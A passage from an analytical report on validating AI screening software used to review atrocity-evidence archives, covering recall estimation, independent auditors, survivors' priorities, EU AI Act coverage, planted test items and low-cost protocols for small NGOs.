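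Yazidi groups have been especially concerned about institutions that stop before trials begin. Thirty-seven organisations, including networks of Yazidi survivors, signed *Concerns about the non-renewal of UNITAD's mandate in Iraq* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2023). At the time, Iraq hadn't tried a single Islamic State member for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, and had no legal framework for using UNITAD's evidence. The signatories feared that closing UNITAD would signal to survivors that their trust "was built for nothing". Survivors had repeatedly said that they would not trust a purely national process. If an archive's staff plan to search it again in ten years, they should expect survivors to ask who will do it.

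Neither the statement nor the IIIM's account of its consultations mentions error rates, so we can't infer from them what recall survivors want. But survivors' demands show that a miss can harm people even when it doesn't affect a conviction. The IIIM recognises families' right to know the truth about what happened to missing relatives. Suppose an archive holds 20 death registers from one prison. Five may be enough to prove to a court that guards killed prisoners there, so a prosecutor could reasonably leave the other 15 unread. But if the twentieth register is missed, a family whose son is listed only there won't know whether he is dead.

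The European Court of Human Rights treats disappearances as a continuing wrong, and the duty to investigate can last as long as a person's fate is unknown. An archive therefore needs a separate search for the names of missing people, with its own estimate of misses, even after prosecutors have what they need.

### Who should choose?

Statistics can answer some of these questions but not others:

| Question | How to answer it |
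|---|---|
| How many relevant items did the review probably miss? | Random sample of everything screened |
| How much reading would it take to find most of them? | Samples at different score levels |
| Does the software miss more in one language or region? | Separate sample for each group |
| How many hours is another relevant item worth? | Choice of values |
| Should an order count for more than another video? | Choice of values, informed by the law |
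| Should one country's request wait while staff search further for another's? | Choice of values |

Whoever sets the software's cut-off may answer the last three questions without noticing. A technician can explain how much staff time each cut-off would require and how much evidence it would miss, but has no special authority to decide how long a family should wait. The head of the institution is accountable for how it uses its staff, so he or she should make the decision openly and give reasons. Governments share the responsibility because they decide how many staff hours are available.

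Teo argues that victims' needs and wishes should matter most in deciding whether to use AI, and that savings in time and money should serve those needs. Bernard Duhaime, the UN special rapporteur on truth and justice, has also said that victims must be at the centre of thinking about AI in this field (Impunity Watch, 2025). Teo leaves open the option of not using AI. Survivors can make that choice properly only if they know what would happen without it. In a very large archive, most items would stay unread.

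Consulting survivors about an archive has some precedent. When Iraq asked to receive UNITAD's evidence, the Yazidi organisation Yazda consulted survivors' networks and helped pass NGOs' feedback to the UN. An archive could ask similar groups whether its next 1,000 hours should go towards evidence against commanders, a neglected region or the names of missing people. That choice is easier to discuss than whether recall should be 90% or 95%.

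Consultation won't produce a single answer, because victims don't all want the same thing and compete for the same staff hours. Forgione and Mahadinah warn that some groups' memories of a conflict can thrive while others are pushed aside. The best-organised associations are likely to be the easiest to consult, and people whose evidence nobody has found may not know they have a stake. The IIIM holds online meetings for people who can't travel, but has significantly cut the staff time for developing its work with victims.

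The European court requires authorities to involve the next of kin as far as their legitimate interests demand, but not to take every step a relative requests. That seems a sensible model here. Victims should influence what staff look for first, but they can't agree on behalf of the accused to a weaker search for evidence of innocence.

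## Who should check the screening, and how?

If anyone checks the software used to screen atrocity evidence, it is usually the institution that uses it. In a civil case, the opposing party can ask for a test and a judge can order one. Nobody outside the IIIM has a comparable right to find out what its searches missed. A German judge, for example, can't order the IIIM to open its repository, because a 1946 treaty makes UN archives inviolable.

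The UN already has an Office of Internal Oversight Services, and the ICC's member states have set up an independent mechanism to inspect and evaluate the court. Both usually deal with money, management and misconduct, so someone would have to give them, or another body, the job of testing recall.

### Possible checkers

| Checker | Access to the archive | Independence | Risk to confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
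| Internal unit | Full, from the first day | Weak if it reports to whoever runs the software | Very low |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the institution grants | Strong if the institution can't dismiss the auditor | Low if the auditor works on site |
| Judges | Only once there is a case, and often only to what prosecutors hold | Strong | Low |
| Defence | Usually only after charges, and to part of the material | Strong, with a client to protect | High for witnesses |
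| Victims' representatives | Usually very little | Strong, with an interest in the outcome | Moderate |

An internal unit is the easiest to set up. At the IIIM, the person who wrote the *Just Security* article leads both the information systems team and the evidence management team. That probably helps the software fit the work, but its testers should report to someone else. They would also need a colleague who can design a random sample, a skill that certificates in information security or evidence management don't guarantee.

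An outside auditor would have to test the tool on the archive itself, because there may be no certificate to rely on. In January 2021, Grossman and Cormack wrote that no organisation set standards for review tools or certified them, and that the international standard on e-discovery did not cover how to measure their effectiveness. They also described vendors who relabelled ordinary search products as technology-assisted review and cited the 2011 study as proof that these products worked.

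An auditor could check the screening without the institution handing over the archive. The auditor could choose the random numbers that select the validation sample, work on the institution's offline machines and take away only the counts. For the invented archive of two million items, the sample of 29,000 would contain about 29 relevant items. The auditor could reread those, and every item on which two readers disagreed, in a day or so. Checking the items the readers rejected is harder. If the readers had overlooked ten relevant items in the sample, rereading 300 rejected items at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

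Judges have the most authority, but the investigation may be years old by the time they get involved. ICC judges can appoint their own expert, who could examine the prosecutor's screening much as a special master does in an American lawsuit.

Defence lawyers have the best reason to look for gaps, but their duty is to one client, and letting them search the archive may expose witnesses. A lawyer with no role in the case could do the check instead. The ICC Bar Association (ICCBA), whose members represent defendants and victims, has a working group on AI. The ICCBA's *Position Paper* gives the group's mandate as examining the legal and ethical issues that AI raises in international criminal justice. The group could nominate people for audits, though it would need technical help.

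Victims' representatives are better placed to say what to test than to run the test. A survivors' association may know that guards in one prison kept handwritten registers, or which words women from a particular area use for rape.

It is probably best for an internal unit to do the daily testing and for an outside auditor to control the sample and report to the states that fund the institution. Unlike judges and the defence, the auditor can start before there is a suspect, and the auditor has less reason than the staff to hope for a good result. If a case reaches court, the judges and the defence should receive the audit report for the archive and question involved.

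### What the existing rules require

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, is the nearest thing to a common standard. It is not binding, and it covers only material that anyone can find online. Its intended readers include tribunals, national war crimes units, UN investigators and NGOs.

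In the protocol, OHCHR tells investigators to record which tools they use and to make sure they or the developers can explain any automated process in court. Investigators should also use keywords in all relevant languages and correct or report any errors they find. None of these steps involves estimating the errors they haven't found. An annex lists questions to consider before adopting a new tool, such as who owns and funds it and how secure and usable it is, but none about how often it is wrong.

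The protocol does recommend that archivists regularly check a random sample of stored files, but only to detect decay. An institution could follow this advice and confirm that its files are intact, yet still not know how many relevant files nobody has opened.

The UN system also adopted principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022. They include human oversight, transparency and accountability in UN organisations, but no method for measuring errors. The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes applies only to the prosecutor's own office. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy covers AI's potential to facilitate international crimes and commits the office to strengthening its technical capacity for digital evidence. The summary doesn't mention testing the office's own software.

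#### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has firmer rules, but they probably don't apply to most evidence screening. The maker of a "high-risk" system must declare how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it. The high-risk uses in law enforcement, listed in an annex to the Act, include evaluating the reliability of evidence (European Union, 2024). These uses count as high-risk because, according to the Act's preamble, accuracy, reliability and transparency are particularly important in law enforcement, partly to ensure "accountability and effective redress".

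Whether screening counts as evaluating reliability depends on how courts and regulators read the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive. The Commission gives the example of software that sorts child abuse images so that police know which to examine first. In its view, such systems "do not evaluate the reliability of evidence" because they only filter or preselect material. It also exempts a program that indexes and tags financial documents, because it considers this a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

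By the same reasoning, the high-risk rules would cover a program that checks whether a video of a killing is a deepfake, but not software that ranks such videos and so determines whether anyone watches them. Only the maker of the deepfake checker would have to declare its accuracy. An error by either program can lose a case, and ranking errors are harder to notice.

Some screening could still be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's examples include software that uses witnesses' descriptions and other personal data to single out potential suspects. The Commission would also judge connected programs together, so a filter that looks harmless could lose its exemption if it feeds a system that scores the reliability of evidence. A maker can't avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a person to approve the output.

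The draft dates from 19 May 2026 and has no timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The duties also do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

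The law enforcement list covers police and prosecutors in EU countries, anyone working on their behalf, and EU bodies that support them, such as Europol. It doesn't cover UN investigators working under their own mandate. The Act also exempts international organisations that use AI in law enforcement cooperation with EU countries, if they offer adequate safeguards. This exemption would probably help the ICC.

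Even if the Act applied in full, the institution would still have to run its own test. A maker can declare only the accuracy it measured in its own tests, and that figure may be a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on a particular archive, as VFRAME's 98.9% recall shows.

### A protocol for atrocity archives

The steps below combine what civil litigants already do with proposals for conditions that they don't face.

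1. **Write a plan before screening starts.** The plan sets out the question, the stopping rule and recall targets for the whole archive and for groups such as handwritten pages, a minority dialect and exculpatory evidence. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend defining completion and documenting the validation plan in advance, as careful civil litigants do. The subgroup targets are a proposal.
2. **Draw a sealed validation sample.** Staff draw it from everything in the archive before any filter removes items, and qualified people judge it blind. Both the Broiler Chicken protocol's blind judging and a single sample across the whole collection, which Ahmadia and colleagues recommend when a review combines several methods, come from civil practice. Having an outside auditor select the sample and hold the answers is a proposal.
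3. **Plant known items.** Staff send items they know to be relevant through the whole process and see how many come out. This is a proposal.
4. **Log every exclusion.** The log records which filter, program version or person set each item aside, when, and with what score. Civil litigants have agreed to log changes to an AI's instructions and to list files they can't process. A record for every item is a proposal.
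5. **Publish the lower bound on recall.** The institution opens the sample and reports the raw counts, the lower bound for each group and the number of unreadable files. Civil litigants often report recall to each other. Publishing it is a proposal.
6. **Read what the review missed.** Investigators receive every relevant item that turned up only in the sample, and look for shared causes. In civil practice, the opponent receives these items.
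7. **Validate again after a change.** Civil litigants do this when a review fails its test and resumes. Repeating the test for years afterwards is a proposal, because a lawsuit ends and an archive may not.

The log in step 4 goes beyond the Berkeley Protocol, in which OHCHR advises against recording all search results because this would be "unduly burdensome". That makes sense for a person browsing the internet, but screening software can write the log automatically. At 200 characters per item, a log of two million exclusions would take up about 400 megabytes.

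The seal in step 2 needs an exception. Suppose a sample reader finds a hospital record that gives a detained commander an alibi. Keeping it from investigators until the review ends would protect the statistics but could leave an innocent man in prison. The reader should pass it on immediately, and the auditor should record the breach and keep the item out of the software's training data. The same applies to evidence that someone is in danger.

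Institutions may resist publishing a lower bound on recall because defence lawyers could quote it. A lawyer who learns that recall for handwritten pages may be as low as 40% will reasonably ask for another search of those pages. That can delay a trial, but it is better to have the argument while the pages can still be searched than after a conviction. However, a suspect might learn from a published figure that a small investigation exists, so the institution could publish annual figures for the archive and give the case-specific ones to the judges.

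### Planted items

A validation sample estimates how much evidence the whole process misses, but planted items are better at showing where in the process it is lost. Airports test screeners the same way, by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

An archive could plant documents and recordings from past cases that the software has never seen. Staff might print an order, fold it, scan it badly and add it to a copy of an incoming hard drive. They should never add it to the evidence store, where someone might later mistake it for a genuine find. The auditor needs a register of all the plants, and staff must remove them before anyone exports the results. The archive shouldn't already hold a copy of a planted item, or software that removes duplicates may delete the plant.

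Here is an invented test with 60 plants:

| | Planted | Text usable after OCR or transcription | Flagged by the software | Recognised by an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed orders | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Handwritten lists | 20 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Voice messages | 20 | 17 | 13 | 9 |

The process loses 13 of the handwritten lists, nine of them before the screening software has anything useful to score. Better OCR would help with those nine. Voice messages are lost at all three stages, so staff would have to work on each stage. Staff can run this test in the first week of a review, which fits Ahmadia and colleagues' advice to test early and catch problems before the end.

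The process found 34 of the 60 planted documents, or 57%, but this is not an estimate of recall, because staff planted equal numbers of each kind and the archive may contain 50 typed orders for every handwritten list. The test also can't show whether the process misses euphemisms or kinds of document that the staff don't know about, because they wouldn't think to plant them. Analysts may also learn to spot a plant by its odd date or missing context.

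As with linkage documents from past trials, poor results are more informative than good ones, because known items are probably easier than average to find.

### When to validate again

How much work a new validation takes depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What staff can reuse | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Software or settings | The sample and its judgments | Run the new version on the sample |
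| The question | The sample, but not its judgments | Judge every sampled item again |
| The archive | The sample and judgments for the old part | Draw and judge a sample of the new items |

If investigators rewrite the instructions after reading the missed items in step 6, they can no longer use the same sample for a fair test of the new instructions. So it may be worth drawing and judging a spare sample at the start, while the readers are still familiar with the question.

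Testing four new versions a year on the same sample raises the risk of a false pass, just as certifying four quarterly deliveries does. In both cases, using a sample with 42 relevant items instead of 29 would keep the risk for the whole year at 5%.

Cloud companies may change a model without announcing it. To detect this, staff can run the same 500 ordinary items through the software every week and compare its decisions with the previous week's. Even a few unexpected changes would be a reason to open the log and perhaps to run the full test. These 500 items should be separate from the sealed sample because staff will see them repeatedly.

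The ICC has decided to give up its American software. It should treat each replacement that affects how staff read, search or rank evidence as a change of software, even if the new product has the same features.

### Misses that surface later

Some misses come to light years after a review. A witness may mention an order that turns out to be in the archive, or a court in another country may use a document that the archive also holds. Staff can then check the log to see what happened to the item. Perhaps OCR garbled it, the software ranked it too low, or an analyst read it and rejected it. It may also have been irrelevant to the question at the time, like the Facebook photo of Amjad Youssef before anyone was looking for his face.

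Staff can calculate a rate from these discoveries only if they count the relevant items the review found as well as those it missed. Suppose witnesses and foreign cases lead them to 40 relevant items within the scope of an earlier review. According to the log, the review found 30 of them and rejected ten. Recall for these items is 75%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 87%.

The 40 items aren't a random sample, because witnesses tend to remember important documents and foreign courts mostly hear about well-known crimes. The result is still useful because it doesn't depend on the archive's own readers recognising what they missed. Staff should leave out items they found with the same software, because including them would make the software look better than it is.

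Doctors have long measured breast cancer screening in this way. If a woman gets a clear result and is then diagnosed with cancer before her next screening, they count that interval cancer as a miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Interval cancers were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance.

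The 80.5% recall figure includes misses that no one could have counted on the day of the screening. An archive would learn much less by only asking its analysts whether they were happy with the software. But a missed cancer usually comes to light because the woman becomes ill and sees a doctor, whereas a missed order in an archive produces no such sign. A lack of later discoveries could mean that the screening was excellent or that nobody went back to look.

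The trial also doesn't support leaving most items unread, because at least one radiologist examined every mammogram. The AI helped decide whether a second radiologist would examine it too. Even with about 106,000 women, the trial's result on interval cancers was uncertain, so an archive that gets about a hundred new requests a year couldn't expect a clear answer from randomly assigning some of them to software and others to ordinary searches.

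### Can people oversee what they never see?

People who review only what the software selected can correct its false alarms but not its misses. They may also greatly overestimate how much they have found. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%.

Requiring a human to approve every decision therefore offers little protection if analysts review only the flagged items. Mixing some rejected items into their queue would help, and is also a sensible precaution against drift. In the invented archive, adding one rejected item for every 20 flagged ones would give analysts another 2,000 items to read, which would take about 33 hours.

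What analysts learn depends heavily on which 2,000 discards they read. A random sample from the whole discard set would contain 0.2 relevant items on average, and analysts would probably conclude that the software never misses anything. A sample from the 60,000 highest-scoring discards would typically contain about six, so analysts would see real misses while there was still time to ask why the software had rejected them. The sealed sample would still be necessary because it also covers the bottom of the ranking.

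Overseers also need the power to pause exclusions. An analyst who finds three rejected transfer orders from the same prison should be able to pause exclusions for that prison's files without first proving that recall is too low. Staff could use the log to find other files that the software rejected for similar reasons.

### What a small organisation can afford

An NGO with two analysts can't judge 29,000 sampled items. It may not have to, because a small archive can often be screened without having the software exclude anything. Reading 20,000 items at one minute each takes one person about two months. If the software only sets the reading order, the analysts see the most promising items in the first week and eventually read the rest.

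Suppose instead that the NGO has 200,000 items, 1% of them relevant. The software flags 10,000, including 1,800 of the 2,000 relevant ones. The analysts can't read the other 190,000, but they can sample them:

| Time spent reading discards | Discards read | Relevant items in the sample | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 480 | 0 | 60% |
| One week | 2,400 | 2 | 78% |

The table shows typical results for such an archive, assuming the analysts judged the flagged items correctly. A lower bound of 78% after a week's work is respectable, and the NGO can report it even if it had hoped for 90%. That bound is much easier to reach here than in the invented archive because relevant items are ten times as common.

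An organisation with little time can also do the quickest parts of the protocol. Writing a plan takes an afternoon, the software can keep the log, and two people could prepare and trace 30 planted items in a day or two. An organisation with even less time should at least count its unreadable files, keep everything it excludes, and tell any prosecutor who receives its material that it hasn't measured recall.

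Outside auditors are harder to afford, but organisations could check each other. The IIIM and its counterpart for Myanmar already exchange knowledge about managing information, and each could lend the other an analyst for a week to select the sample and reread the disputed items. NGOs could do the same if their sources agree. It would be better for donors to pay a shared auditor to visit a dozen archives a year, because two organisations that audit each other may be reluctant to criticise. The auditor would also learn which tools fail on which kinds of material, something no archive can find out alone.
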